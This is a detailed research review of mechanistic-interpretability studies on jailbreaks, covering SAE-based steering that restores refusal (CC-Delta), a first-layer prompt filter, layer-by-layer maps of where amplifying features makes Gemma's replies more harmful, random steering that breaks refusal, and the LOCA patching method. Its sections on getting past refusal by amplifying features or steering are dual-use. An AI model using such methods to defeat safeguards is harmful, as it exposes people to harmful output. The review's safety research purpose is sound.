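The closest comparison is dense steering at the same layer, using the average difference between the activations for plain and jailbreak prompts. The researchers measured how much each method reduced performance on MMLU, on the instruction-following test IFEval, and on fluency. They then reported the safest setting that kept every loss within a limit, which in the table is 10 percentage points for the twelve fixed attacks and 25 for PAIR.

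| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, no steering | 53.9% | 56.2% | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| Safety, CC-Delta | 63.3% | 70.5% | 74.1% | 70.4% |
| Safety, dense steering | 60.4% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| IFEval, no steering | 65.7% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 80.2% |
| IFEval, CC-Delta | 56.4% | 71.9% | 77.7% | 72.8% |
| IFEval, dense steering | 55.9% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 71.5% |
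| Safety against PAIR, no steering | 22.0% | 19.4% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Safety against PAIR, CC-Delta | 67.5% | 34.1% | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| Safety against PAIR, dense steering | 48.4% | 22.4% | 18.3% | 27.5% |

On the fixed attacks, CC-Delta clearly beats dense steering in Llama and Qwen, but its lead is small in Gemma 2 2B and almost zero in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, dense steering did better on the attack types used for selection. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, later found dense steering ahead in the same model, in tests that removed refusal instead of strengthening it. CC-Delta may also benefit from having two adjustable settings, the number of features and the strength. Dense steering has only the strength, so there are fewer chances to find a setting just within the limit.

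With no limit on the losses, CC-Delta raised safety to about 99% in every model, but fluency fell to 20% or lower, so many of those replies were probably incoherent.

Other defences could be safer than CC-Delta with a similar or smaller loss in performance. Latent adversarial training, a form of fine-tuning, raised Qwen's safety score to 79.5% and lowered its IFEval score by 3.7 points. That was half the loss with CC-Delta, but the training used about twice as much data. Filtering the prompts with OpenAI's moderation service gave safety scores of 79% to 84% across the four models. The filter leaves the model unchanged, but the comparison didn't count any harmless prompts the filter might block.

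### Unseen attacks and the cost to instruction-following

CC-Delta also did better than dense steering on the unseen attacks in all four models. These attacks include re-writers, whose prompts may not contain the original request, so the selected features must respond to more than the five templates. But steering that made the model more cautious in general would also transfer to new attacks, so this result doesn't show that wrappers and re-writers change the same features.

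PAIR was much harder to stop. When each loss was limited to 10 points, CC-Delta raised safety only to between 25% and 36%. The higher figures in the table came with an average loss of 8 to 13 points across the three utility measures. Assogba and colleagues did not test gradient-optimised suffixes, the type of attack that Arditi and colleagues had studied in Qwen 1.8B.

Instruction-following declined most. At the 10-point limit, IFEval scores fell by about 7 to 9 points, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found large losses on MMLU when they steered single features. Performance on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts, declined more slowly than on IFEval as safety rose.

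Assogba and colleagues found that IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as safety rose, and suggest that jailbreaks and instruction-following are closely linked. The design of the comparison may contribute to this tradeoff, because a wrapper places a request inside instructions and steering pushes the model back towards its state without them. Some of the selected features may therefore affect how strongly the model follows instructions of any kind.

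### What each part of the method adds

Assogba and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them in Llama, where CC-Delta's lead over dense steering was largest. Averaging over all tokens instead of the matched ones made the model lose utility much faster as safety rose. Keeping the matched tokens but ranking features only by their average shift also made results substantially worse. Removing both the matching and the statistical tests ruined fluency and MMLU scores.

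They also tried token matching with dense steering, but safety then no longer improved as they steered harder. They suspect that the dense vector needs information from the jailbreak's own tokens, which matching leaves out. If so, the average change on the request's words is mostly unrelated to refusal, and the SAE helps by letting researchers keep only a small part of that change.

Effective steering usually required tens to hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues think this may explain why earlier studies that steered only a handful found SAEs ineffective. Using so many features also makes the result harder to interpret. The fixed shifts add up to a single dense vector, and the safety results show the effect of that vector as a whole, so a feature could be part of it without contributing to the effect.

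The ranking measures how consistently a feature changes, not how it affects the reply, so it can't show which features contribute. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that methods based mainly on statistical selection are not the best for steering, and reports better results after including features with similar representations. CC-Delta's list may therefore omit useful features.

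The usual measures of SAE quality didn't predict which SAE would work best either. Assogba and colleagues compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different levels of sparsity and found no consistent relation between steering quality and either the number of active features or the reconstruction error.

### Do jailbreaks mute existing features?

Assogba and colleagues examined the 25 highest-ranked features in Llama. All 25 were weaker on the request's words when a jailbreak surrounded the request, and 19 were inactive in every jailbreak prompt used for selection. The researchers take this as a sign that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that are active on the plain request, rather than by introducing new ones.

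This fits Yeo's finding that refusal features weaken when jailbreaks succeed, and extends it to the words of the request, which Yeo's suffixes could not affect. However, the six remaining features weakened by very different amounts. One fell from an average strength of 12.6 to 2.4, and another only from 11.7 to 9.5.

The ranking partly favours this result. The five templates supplied equal numbers of pairs, so a new feature that only one template activates shifts in at most a fifth of them, and its median shift and score are both zero. A new feature can rank highly only if at least three templates activate it. By contrast, a feature that is active on most plain requests and disappears inside any long template can easily rank near the top. Each jailbreak template could therefore introduce many features of its own without any of them appearing among the top 25.

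The comparison also lacks a harmless control. Placing a long passage before any request changes the activations on the request's words, whether or not the passage is a jailbreak. The 95% filter removes only the most widespread of these changes. Running the same test with harmful requests inside harmless text of similar length, or with harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates, would help separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of having any text around the request.

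The labels of the top 25 features show little connection to safety. The first concerns freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others concern music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java code. Assogba and colleagues chose not to use labels to select features, and they say it remains difficult to treat individual features as explanations of behaviour.

Another concern is that 20 of the 25 features have average strengths between 10.7 and 11.0 on plain requests, even though their labels have nothing in common. A shared technical cause, such as scaling or one unusual token, seems more likely than 20 separate concepts with nearly the same strength. Four of the 25 features also have no recorded activations on Neuronpedia.

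Luo and colleagues describe one possible cause. The software library SAE Lens did not automatically apply Llama Scope's activation scaling and thresholds, and they found that leaving these steps out produced degenerate feature activations. Assogba and colleagues used the same library, possibly in a different version, and list the Llama SAE as TopK, although its developers released it with fixed thresholds. If they ran it as TopK, some features may have stopped activating only because stronger ones displaced them. These possibilities are a reason to repeat the measurement, but they don't show that the finding is wrong.

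CC-Delta's steering results provide separate evidence, because adding the features back makes harmful replies less common. This comes close to the restoration test that Yeo's jailbreak comparison lacked, but CC-Delta adds the same amount at almost every token, including those in the reply, whereas the drop in feature strength was measured only on the words of the request. A closer test would restore each feature only on those words, and only to its strength in the plain request.

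### One middle layer per model

CC-Delta provides little evidence about which layer a jailbreak affects. Assogba and colleagues steered one layer in each model: layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 in Llama and 19 of 28 in Qwen. Earlier work had reported that steering works best in middle layers, so they began at the middle layer, tried the layers just before and after it, and kept the one with the best balance of safety and utility on validation data.

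The paper's appendix describes this procedure but gives no scores for the rejected layers, so it's unclear whether the chosen layers were much better than their neighbours or nearly the same. For Qwen, only the layer 19 SAE was available. The choice was also limited for Gemma 2 9B, where testing the layers next to 20 would have required SAEs trained on the base model.

This procedure doesn't test the early or late layers, so the change on the request's words may have begun many layers before the one steered. Dense steering at the same layer is a fair comparison of methods, but it doesn't show where the change began either.

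### Jailbreak concepts in the first layer

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) had looked for jailbreak-related features at the opposite end of the range of layers. Their system, LLMSymGuard (later renamed ConceptGuard), reads features from the attention part of the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and uses them to block prompts. They chose this layer because earlier research had found that shallow layers mainly represent simple concepts.

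They trained their own SAE with 8,192 features on 1,500 harmful prompts, which GPT-4.1 had rewritten as indirect questions. Only 473 features had an average activation above their cut-off. They classed 339 of these as "junk" and 134 as "rich", using GPT-4.1 and measures such as the variety of words that activated each feature. For example, one junk feature activated on the word "here" in an opening phrase that every prompt shared, while one rich feature activated on passages about crime, law enforcement and evasion.

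All 134 rich features were strongly active in several categories of harm. Of these, 131 were active on prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, the category with the most labels in the training data.

Aswal and Hudelot then tested several rules for blocking prompts, using 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The best rule blocked a prompt if at least eight rich features were unusually strong on the same token. It caught 78.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 39.2% of the harmful prompts and blocked no harmless ones, while the chat model refused 21.6% of the harmful prompts and 1.6% of the harmless ones. Blocking any prompt with even one unusually strong rich feature caught 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of the harmless ones. The figures for these rules come from the best settings in a search over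 many thresholds, so performance on new prompts could be lower.

The system shows that a classifier can detect signs of harmful content from the first layer. This is unsurprising because the words of the prompt are already there, and a classifier that saw only the text could use many of the same signs. The blocking rule works outside the model and doesn't change any activations, so it would work just as well if later layers ignored the rich features. Only editing the features could show whether the model uses them. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that they studied only one point in the first layer and that other layers might reveal interacting concepts.

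Even editing a feature may not confirm its label if the edit tests only that feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) recommend steering features at several strengths, both alone and in groups, and comparing the results with those from random directions. In one of their tests, the model could still complete unrelated control tasks when they suppressed any one of three features, but its answers were reduced to placeholder text when they suppressed all three.

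## April 2026: searching every layer from the harmful words in a prompt

CC-Delta, which compared a request with and without its jailbreak, steered only one middle layer in each model. Das and colleagues (2026) searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features that respond to the harmful words in a prompt, amplified those features one layer at a time, and recorded at which layers this made the model's replies more harmful. This is the most direct attempt so far to find which layers of a model are vulnerable.

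The researchers wanted something more specific than the refusal direction, which is the same for every request. They proposed that each prompt has its own small groups of features through which the model can be pushed into a harmful answer, and that a single word of the prompt is enough to find them.

The prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled by type of harm, not from a collection of jailbreaks. Amplification takes the place of the jailbreak, so the map shows where an edit can make replies more harmful. This may differ from where a role-play template or a suffix acts.

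### From an unsafe answer to a word in the prompt

Das and colleagues used 265 prompts covering BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm, about 19 per category on average. They used only examples with a single category label, so that features for one kind of harm would not interfere with those for another.

The researchers first extracted harmful concepts from the unsafe response, which often spells out what the request only hints at. They then used a generator based on earlier work on steering to get a direction in the residual stream for each concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had compared many ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and of detecting concepts in them. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. A new method that learns one direction per concept did well at both. The generator supplies this kind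 of direction for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

The next step finds the word in the prompt that best matches the concept. Let v be the concept direction and h(20, t) the activation at layer 20 for prompt token t. The match can be written as a cosine similarity:

match(t) = v · h(20, t) / (‖v‖ ‖h(20, t)‖)

The search uses only layer 20 to select the token with the highest match. That token's features then become candidates for amplification at every layer.

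To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the prompt is "How do I trick my brother into eating broccoli?", the concept is deception, and activations have only two dimensions. Let v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Activation at layer 20 | Match with "deception" |
|---|---|---|
| trick | (2.0, 1.5) | 0.96 |
| eating | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 |
| broccoli | (3.0, −1.0) | 0.32 |
| brother | (4.0, −3.0) | 0.00 |

The search picks "trick" even though the activation vector for "brother" is twice as long, because cosine similarity does not depend on length. The SAE at each layer then lists the features active on "trick", which might include one for jokes at layer 7 and one for lying at layer 18.

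### Grouping, amplifying and scoring

A token can activate dozens of features at each layer, so Das and colleagues grouped them in three ways. The first used clustering, which puts similar features together. The second used hierarchical linkage, which starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The third took the features of a single matching token, without any wider grouping.

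They amplified the top features in each group at one layer, let the model write a reply, and had a judge rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5. Write s(p, 0) for the score of the unsteered reply to prompt p, and s(p, l) for the score after steering at layer l. Layer l is vulnerable for that prompt if

s(p, l) > s(p, 0)

and the map counts the prompts for which this holds at each layer.

Suppose the unsteered reply about the broccoli scores 1. Steering at layer 7 raises the score to 2, steering at layer 18 raises it to 4, and steering at any other layer leaves it at 1. Layers 7 and 18 then count as vulnerable for this prompt, and each layer's total goes up by one. The rule counts a one-point rise the same as a three-point rise, so a layer with many slight changes can look more vulnerable than one with a few severe ones.

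### The map over 26 layers

Of 10,306 steered responses, 17.4% scored higher than the unsteered response. When Das and colleagues rewrote the prompts to be benign, the figure was 6.0%. Large changes were less common. Of the responses that first scored 1, steering raised 4.8% to a 4 or 5.

The increases were concentrated in layers 14 to 25, with a separate early peak at layer 7. Prompts about violence, and about aiding or inciting crime, were easier to steer than most. Each category had few prompts, so the ranking of categories is less reliable than the pattern across layers.

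Even the overall pattern locates the concentration only broadly, in layers 14 to 25, which are 12 of the model's 26 layers. Counts per layer can also mislead if some layers received more steering attempts than others. The 10,306 attempts can't be divided equally among 26 layers, although the imbalance may be tiny. Dividing each layer's count by its number of attempts would correct for this.

The researchers also compared their search with a baseline that steers a fixed layer. The search produced 26 responses with the top score and the baseline produced 17, but their total numbers of responses differed. If the search had made 1,000 attempts and the baseline 500, for example, the baseline would have the higher rate, 3.4% against 2.6%. The raw counts are therefore weak evidence about whether searching every layer is worthwhile.

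Single-token grouping produced about as much harm as full clustering, so Das and colleagues conclude that individual harmful tokens are enough to locate the relevant features. If they are right, researchers can skip the clustering. But the two methods could also perform equally well because the choice of features matters little. Researchers could test this by amplifying features from an unrelated token in the same prompt, such as "brother" in the example, and features chosen at random.

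### Would random features have done the same?

Das and colleagues include a control that changes the prompt, but not one that keeps the harmful prompt and amplifies random features by the same amount.

The benign rewrites can't replace it. A disrupted model may stop refusing a harmful question and answer it, but a benign question gives it nothing harmful to answer. The gap between 17.4% and 6.0% therefore shows that the harmfulness of the prompt matters, but not that the selected features do.

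Random edits can make chat models comply with some harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families along random directions while the models answered such requests. The unsteered models complied with none of them, and random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so they can't explain the increase.

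In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions and randomly chosen SAE features both produced harmful replies 4.6% of the time over 100 requests. Das and colleagues report 4.8% for large increases from the lowest score. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models, judges and scoring rules differ too much, but nobody has shown that features selected through the pipeline do better than randomly chosen ones.

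When He and colleagues steered a random feature in Qwen3, refusals of unsafe prompts nearly disappeared, but phrase matching probably exaggerated the drop by counting nonsense as a non-refusal. Das and colleagues' harm scores avoid this error because nonsense contains little for a judge to rate as harmful.

A random control can also have no effect. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of Gemma-2-9B-it, researchers fixed 250 refusal-related features at layer 20 to the strengths they have on prompts the model refuses. They did this for two groups of features while the model answered ordinary questions. One group caused refusals in 8 of 50 cases, and the other in 7 of 50. Random features of matched magnitude caused none in 150. An effect as small as 14% can therefore be convincing when the control causes no refusals.

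That experiment tried to induce refusals, whereas Das and colleagues tried to bypass them. A random push is unlikely to make a model refuse a question about learning Spanish, but it can easily disrupt a refusal the model would otherwise have produced. The control therefore matters more for mapping vulnerability than for testing features that induce refusal.

### Features about the weather

Some of the features that raised harmfulness had labels, such as weather, with no obvious connection to harm. This may be because labels are often a poor guide to a feature's effect. A feature may also be active on a harmful word for reasons such as the word's grammar or its place in the sentence.

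But one would also expect this if many features can disrupt a refusal. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, and 668 of them produced a harmful reply to at least five of the 100 requests. The most effective ones represented harmless concepts. One that responded to modal verbs worked on 35 requests. Features that worked on one prompt generally transferred poorly to others, so each prompt can have its own list of effective features even when those features have no special role in safety.

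Korznikov and colleagues also compared harmful features with a known refusal direction and found cosine similarities near zero. They suggest that steering interferes with how a refusal forms, rather than just subtracting the finished signal. If so, an effective feature may represent neither harm nor refusal, and its layer is where the computation is easily disturbed.

Features whose labels do concern harm raise a different problem. Amplifying a violence feature may simply make the model write more about violence, which would raise the judge's score without weakening the model's tendency to refuse. The benign rewrites help detect this if they received the same features, because such a feature should also push violent content into a reply to a benign prompt. Judging by the 6.0% figure, this probably happens sometimes, but at a lower rate than the total rise on harmful prompts. It may still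 happen more easily on harmful prompts, because the amplified topic fits the conversation.

### How much a score changes by itself

A higher score after steering could also be due to chance. Language models often choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so two replies to the same prompt can differ in harmfulness even without steering.

Das and colleagues steered the model with Neuronpedia's tool. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering* documentation, users can set the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token, but at higher temperatures a reply can be reproduced only with the same seed. The researchers don't report their settings or how much the scores vary when the same prompt is run again.

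Suppose an unsteered model's replies to one prompt score 1 nine times out of ten and 3 the other time. The researcher runs it once and records a 1. Even if steering has no effect, 26 steered runs, one at each layer, will produce an average of 2.6 replies that score 3, and those layers will be wrongly counted as vulnerable. Prompts with a recorded score of 1 are especially prone to this error because their scores can't fall.

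Again, benign rewrites give too low an estimate of the chance rate. The replies to a benign prompt may vary in wording and still all score 1, but the same randomness can switch the reply to a harmful prompt near the border of refusal from a refusal to an answer. Running each harmful prompt several times without steering would show how many of the 17.4% are real increases.

Chance alone wouldn't explain why the increases cluster in certain layers, because if the scores varied by the same amount wherever the steering took place, every layer would have a similar count. Noise is therefore more reason to doubt the percentage than the pattern across layers, and more reason to doubt the single peak at layer 7 than a band 12 layers wide.

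### Another reason for the late layers

The late band has another possible explanation, unrelated to safety. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied which features can change the output of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 100 features from every layer, regardless of topic, and distinguished between input and output features.

They first used the logit lens to list the 20 vocabulary tokens that each feature promotes most directly. This technique applies the model's final conversion into token scores to a vector, here the feature's decoder vector, skipping the layers in between. Input features are active on the tokens in their lists, while output features make those tokens more likely when amplified.

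To measure the second property, Arad and colleagues ran the model on a neutral opening phrase, with and without amplification. For the highest-ranked token from the feature's list, they combined its rank r and probability p, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary:

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

output score = P with amplification − P without it

A layer 22 feature whose list consisted of forms of "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. A layer 8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an output score close to zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

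In both models, features in the first half of the layers had output scores close to zero. High scores appeared in the last third, which begins at about layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B, close to Das and colleagues' band. These features were a random sample, so amplification may raise harmfulness more often in the late layers simply because amplifying any feature there affects the output words more directly.

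This explanation is incomplete because the output score measures whether a feature promotes its own list of tokens, which favours features in late layers. An early feature can change a reply through later computation and still score close to zero. Lee, Breck and Arditi's features at layer 5 of the chat model did so when they turned answers to harmless questions into refusals. The early peak at layer 7 could be a similar effect, although Das and colleagues used different prompts and a different measure.

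In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, steering in random directions caused the most harmful compliance at layer 16 of 32, and the effect fell sharply in later layers. So general disruption fits the beginning of Das and colleagues' band better than the end, where direct influence on the words seems more likely.

The size of the push also affects any comparison between layers. Korznikov and colleagues scaled each push to the average length of the activations at that layer, while Neuronpedia's default method uses whatever strength the user sets. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) observed in *Mechanistic Permutability* that activations in Gemma 2 generally grow longer with depth, so a push of fixed strength is generally smaller relative to the activations in later layers. For example, a push of 10 is half the length of an activation of 20 but a tenth of the length of an activation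 of 100.

If the strength were the same at every layer, late layers would therefore be pushed less in relative terms, and a concentration in late layers would be more impressive. If the strength increased with depth, the concentration could come partly from the settings. One can't tell which case applies without knowing the strengths.

Arad and colleagues also found that high input and output scores rarely occurred in the same feature, so features chosen because they are active on a word often steer poorly. In some tests, removing features with low output scores more than doubled the average number of promoted tokens in the steered text. The improvement also appeared when they considered only late layers.

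The token-driven search picks features by their activity on a prompt word, the kind of selection Arad and colleagues warn about. It may miss features that would have had a larger effect. Especially in the early layers, a low count might mean that changing the chosen features has little effect, not that the layer has no part in safety. A map based on each layer's most effective features could look quite different.

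### What layer 20 had already decided

The search covers every layer, but the matching tokens and some of the starting features came from layer 20, which is inside the band where the effects were most common. As with Yeo's shortlist, the result may partly reflect where the search began.

Das and colleagues support their choice of layer 20 by citing *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025). That study matched SAE features from Gemma-2-2B with features from Gemma-2-9B by how closely their activity correlated, then measured how similar the matched sets were for different pairs of layers. Similarity was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends.

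This is only indirect support. The highest similarity, 0.73, was between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model. Layer 14 also did best when Son and colleagues compared groups of related words, such as words for emotions. Choosing the layer where the models are most alike would therefore mean choosing layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B. Similarity between two models also doesn't show where either of them best represents a harmful concept.

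A more practical reason for using layer 20 is that the concept directions Wu and colleagues released for the chat model come from that layer, at least those listed on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B-IT* page. A direction from layer 20 can't simply be compared with activations at layer 7.

Choosing tokens at only one layer may do little harm, because the most relevant word in a request is often obvious. In the broccoli example, "trick" would probably be chosen at most layers. The risk is greater for less explicit prompts, where the activation at a late token may contain information that attention has brought in from earlier words. One could check this by choosing tokens at several layers and seeing whether the map changes.

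Starting features are harder to carry over. The SAEs at different layers are trained separately, and the order of their features is arbitrary, as Son and colleagues also note. Feature 100 might respond to lies at layer 20 and to commas at layer 12. A search that reuses feature numbers from layer 20 at other layers is in effect amplifying random features there. Any increase in harmfulness at those layers would then be evidence for the random-feature explanation.

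Balagansky and colleagues tracked features between layers of Gemma 2 by finding the pairing that minimised the squared difference between the features' weights, after adjusting for the growth in activation length. A language model then compared the automatically generated descriptions of the two features in each pair. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers. From about layer 10 onwards, more of them did, and many features persisted over several layers.

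Because features persist across layers, several vulnerable layers may represent a single route to a harmful reply. If the same feature is present at layers 17, 18 and 19, amplifying its counterpart at each layer is nearly the same experiment three times, because the residual stream carries the change forward. The late band could be wide because features last longer there, while a feature in the early layers is counted at only one or two layers. Matching features between layers and counting each one once would give a fairer picture of where the model is vulnerable.

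### The base model or the chat model?

Das and colleagues use the chat suffix "-it" for the 9B model in their follow-up test, but call the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, the name of the base version. Their concept directions come from a generator for the 2B chat model.

The steering tool is also weak evidence for the base model. Neuronpedia's page for the chat model shows only the set of layer 20 directions from *AxBench*, and the site's documentation demonstrates steering with a Gemma Scope feature on the base model. But the documentation also demonstrates steering the chat model with a custom vector, so the site allows steering of either version and the evidence is not conclusive.

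If Das and colleagues did steer the base model, a rise in harmfulness is hard to interpret as a failure of safety training. A base model may give a harmless reply because it goes off topic or continues the prompt with another question. Amplifying features tied to the prompt's key word could bring the reply back on topic, which would raise the judge's score even though the model had never refused.

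*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a set of base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen model, the refusal direction controlled refusal both before and after chat training, and a direction from the chat model could raise or lower refusal in the base model. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

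A map of the base model could therefore still include features involved in refusal. But fewer of the base model's low-scoring replies would be refusals, so a move from 1 to 5 would less often mean that the model had switched from refusing to complying. Sorting the unsteered replies into refusals and other harmless replies, then counting the increases separately for each group, would make the result much clearer for either version.

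### The test on Gemma-2-9B-it

Das and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger 9B chat model, which has 42 layers. The effect was small, and it was stronger in layers 9 and 20 (about 21% and 48% of the way through the model) than in layer 31 (about 74%). In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was mainly concentrated in layers starting a little past the halfway point.

If the pattern in the 2B model carried over to the 9B model, the late layers should have done better. Son and colleagues found that the most similar pair of layers was layer 14 of the 2B model, where the band starts, and layer 19 of the 9B model. By another measure, based on the correlation between individual features, layer 22 of the 2B model corresponds to layer 39 of the 9B model. Layer 31 of the 9B model lies between layers 19 and 39, well inside the region where the 2B results would predict the largest effect.

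Layer 31 isn't generally hard to steer, either. Arad and colleagues found high output scores in the last third of the 9B model, which includes that layer. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, unfiltered SAE features steered the 9B chat model somewhat better at layer 31 than at layer 20 (0.387 versus 0.293). Late features tend to influence words directly, which may help explain the 2B map but can't explain the 9B result.

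Testing only three layers severely limits the search, but Das and colleagues could not easily have avoided this because Lieberum and colleagues released no other residual-stream SAEs for the 9B chat model. Layers 21 to 30 might contain a concentration that the test could not detect. SAEs from the base model would allow a fuller search, but they would fit the chat model less exactly.

If the smaller model was the base version, the two experiments differ in training as well as size. Chat training might have made refusal harder to change by amplifying a few features, or changed which layers respond to the amplification. Running the same search on the 2B chat model would separate the effect of training from that of size. The late concentration has been found in only one small model, and the only test on a larger one gives some evidence against it.

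The experiments in both models tested only what features can do when amplified. Ablation could test whether the models rely on those features without steering, but in experiments from July 2026, ablating features failed in small models.

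## May 2026: explaining one jailbreak at a time

CC-Delta looked for features that many jailbreaks change in the same way. If different attacks work in different ways, a list of features averaged over many prompts may not describe any of them well. In May 2026, Kumar and Ahuja took one successful jailbreak at a time and searched for the few internal changes that would make the model refuse it. Their method, LOCA (for "local, causal"), also records the token where each change was needed.

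### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

The case for separate explanations rests partly on earlier work without SAEs. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the prompts on five open-weight chat models. They report 10,800 prompts, 300 more than 35 × 300, possibly because they included the unmodified requests. The median attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 26% across the models, and no attack was the most successful on all five.

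Kirch and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict from the last prompt token whether an attack would succeed. The main probes used the token's activation averaged over all layers, so they can't show which layer matters. On new prompts from attacks seen in training, accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two, where guessing would give 50%.

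The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted attack averaged less than 70% in most models and often fell below 50%. The exception was Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

A probe can do well on familiar attacks without measuring how they work. If one template succeeds on 60% of requests and another on 5%, a probe that only recognises the template will predict success fairly well. But it will fail on a new template, even if all the attacks have the same effect inside the model. Training each probe on a single attack and testing it on the others would remove this shortcut. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

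*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found more in common between attacks. It studied 25 types of jailbreak on four older chat models. For each type that worked well, it computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that adding the jailbreak made to a middle layer's activations at the end of the instruction. Most pairs of these vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

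They then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. In Qwen1.5 14B, fewer than 1% still succeeded on average, whichever vector they used. In the other three models, the averages ranged from 0% to 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the attacks working. A vector computed from unreadable optimised suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test sets of three models.

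These results are compatible with jailbreaks that suppress refusal in different ways. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activation back towards that of a plain request, which the model refuses, so each vector probably contains some of the refusal direction, however the attack began. Ball and colleagues also point out that a common component is consistent with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. Steering with such a vector at every token can restore refusal without showing what first weakened it.

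There are several possible explanations for what happens earlier. *HARC* proposes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present, since the refusal and harm directions are nearly perpendicular in some layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that jailbreak success correlates with changed paths between features (r = 0.46) and not with weaker safety features, but its p-value implies a sample of only about 30 prompt pairs.

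### Matching two prompts of different length

LOCA starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It copies values from the refused run into the jailbreak run, at one layer, until the model refuses again. Yeo's comparison of refused and successful prompts lacked this kind of restoration test. LOCA needs a rule for matching tokens between the two prompts, because a jailbreak may be many times longer than the original request.

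LOCA ignores the system tokens and matches the post-instruction tokens one to one. It matches the instruction tokens by stretching or shortening the plain request to the length of the jailbreak. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 200, each plain token becomes the reference for 20 consecutive jailbreak tokens. If the plain request is longer, LOCA skips some of the request's tokens.

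This rule does not depend on meaning, so it may match a harmful word in the request with part of a role-play introduction. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also tried matching instruction tokens in Llama-3.1-8B by the similarity of their activations and matching them at random. Both alternatives worked about as well as the original rule.

Kumar and Ahuja suspect that random matching works because most tokens in a plain harmful request lie in the same "safety" region of activation space, so any of them can supply a useful value. If so, the explanations mean something different, because a change at one word of the jailbreak brings in a value typical of requests that the model refuses, rather than undoing what the attack did to that word.

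### Choosing one change, then recalculating

LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Let p be the probabilities after the plain request and q those after the jailbreak. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when the jailbreak makes the usual opening of a refusal very unlikely.

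For every jailbreak token i and every feature, LOCA estimates how much one patch would change this divergence. Write h(i) for the jailbreak's activation at that token, h₀(i) for the matching activation from the plain request, and d for the feature's decoder vector scaled to length one. The score is

score(i, d) = (G(i) · d) × ((h₀(i) − h(i)) · d)

where G(i) is the gradient of the divergence with respect to h(i). The first factor is the slope along the feature's direction, and the second is the gap between the two prompts. This is attribution patching, but with a separate slope for each token.

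Suppose the slope is −0.4 and the gap is 2. The score is (−0.4) × 2 = −0.8, so copying the value from the plain request should lower the divergence by about 0.8, for example from 3.0 to 2.2. A feature that is too strong in the jailbreak can also have a negative score. A slope of 0.3 and a gap of −1 give a score of −0.3, an estimated fall of 0.3. LOCA makes the change with the most negative score, here the first one.

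The patch itself is

h′(i) = h(i) + ((h₀(i) − h(i)) · d) d

This replaces the activation's entire component along the decoder vector, not just the feature's contribution to it. Both formulas take their directions from the SAE's decoder and don't use its encoder, so LOCA can change the activation along a feature's direction even if the feature is inactive in both prompts.

After each patch, LOCA runs the model again with all the patches so far in place and recalculates every score. Suppose the second-best candidate at the start was the same feature on the next token, with an estimated fall of 0.7. The first patch may already have supplied most of that information, so the new estimate might be only 0.1, while another feature's is now 0.5. A method that ranks the candidates only once would still patch the near-duplicate second.

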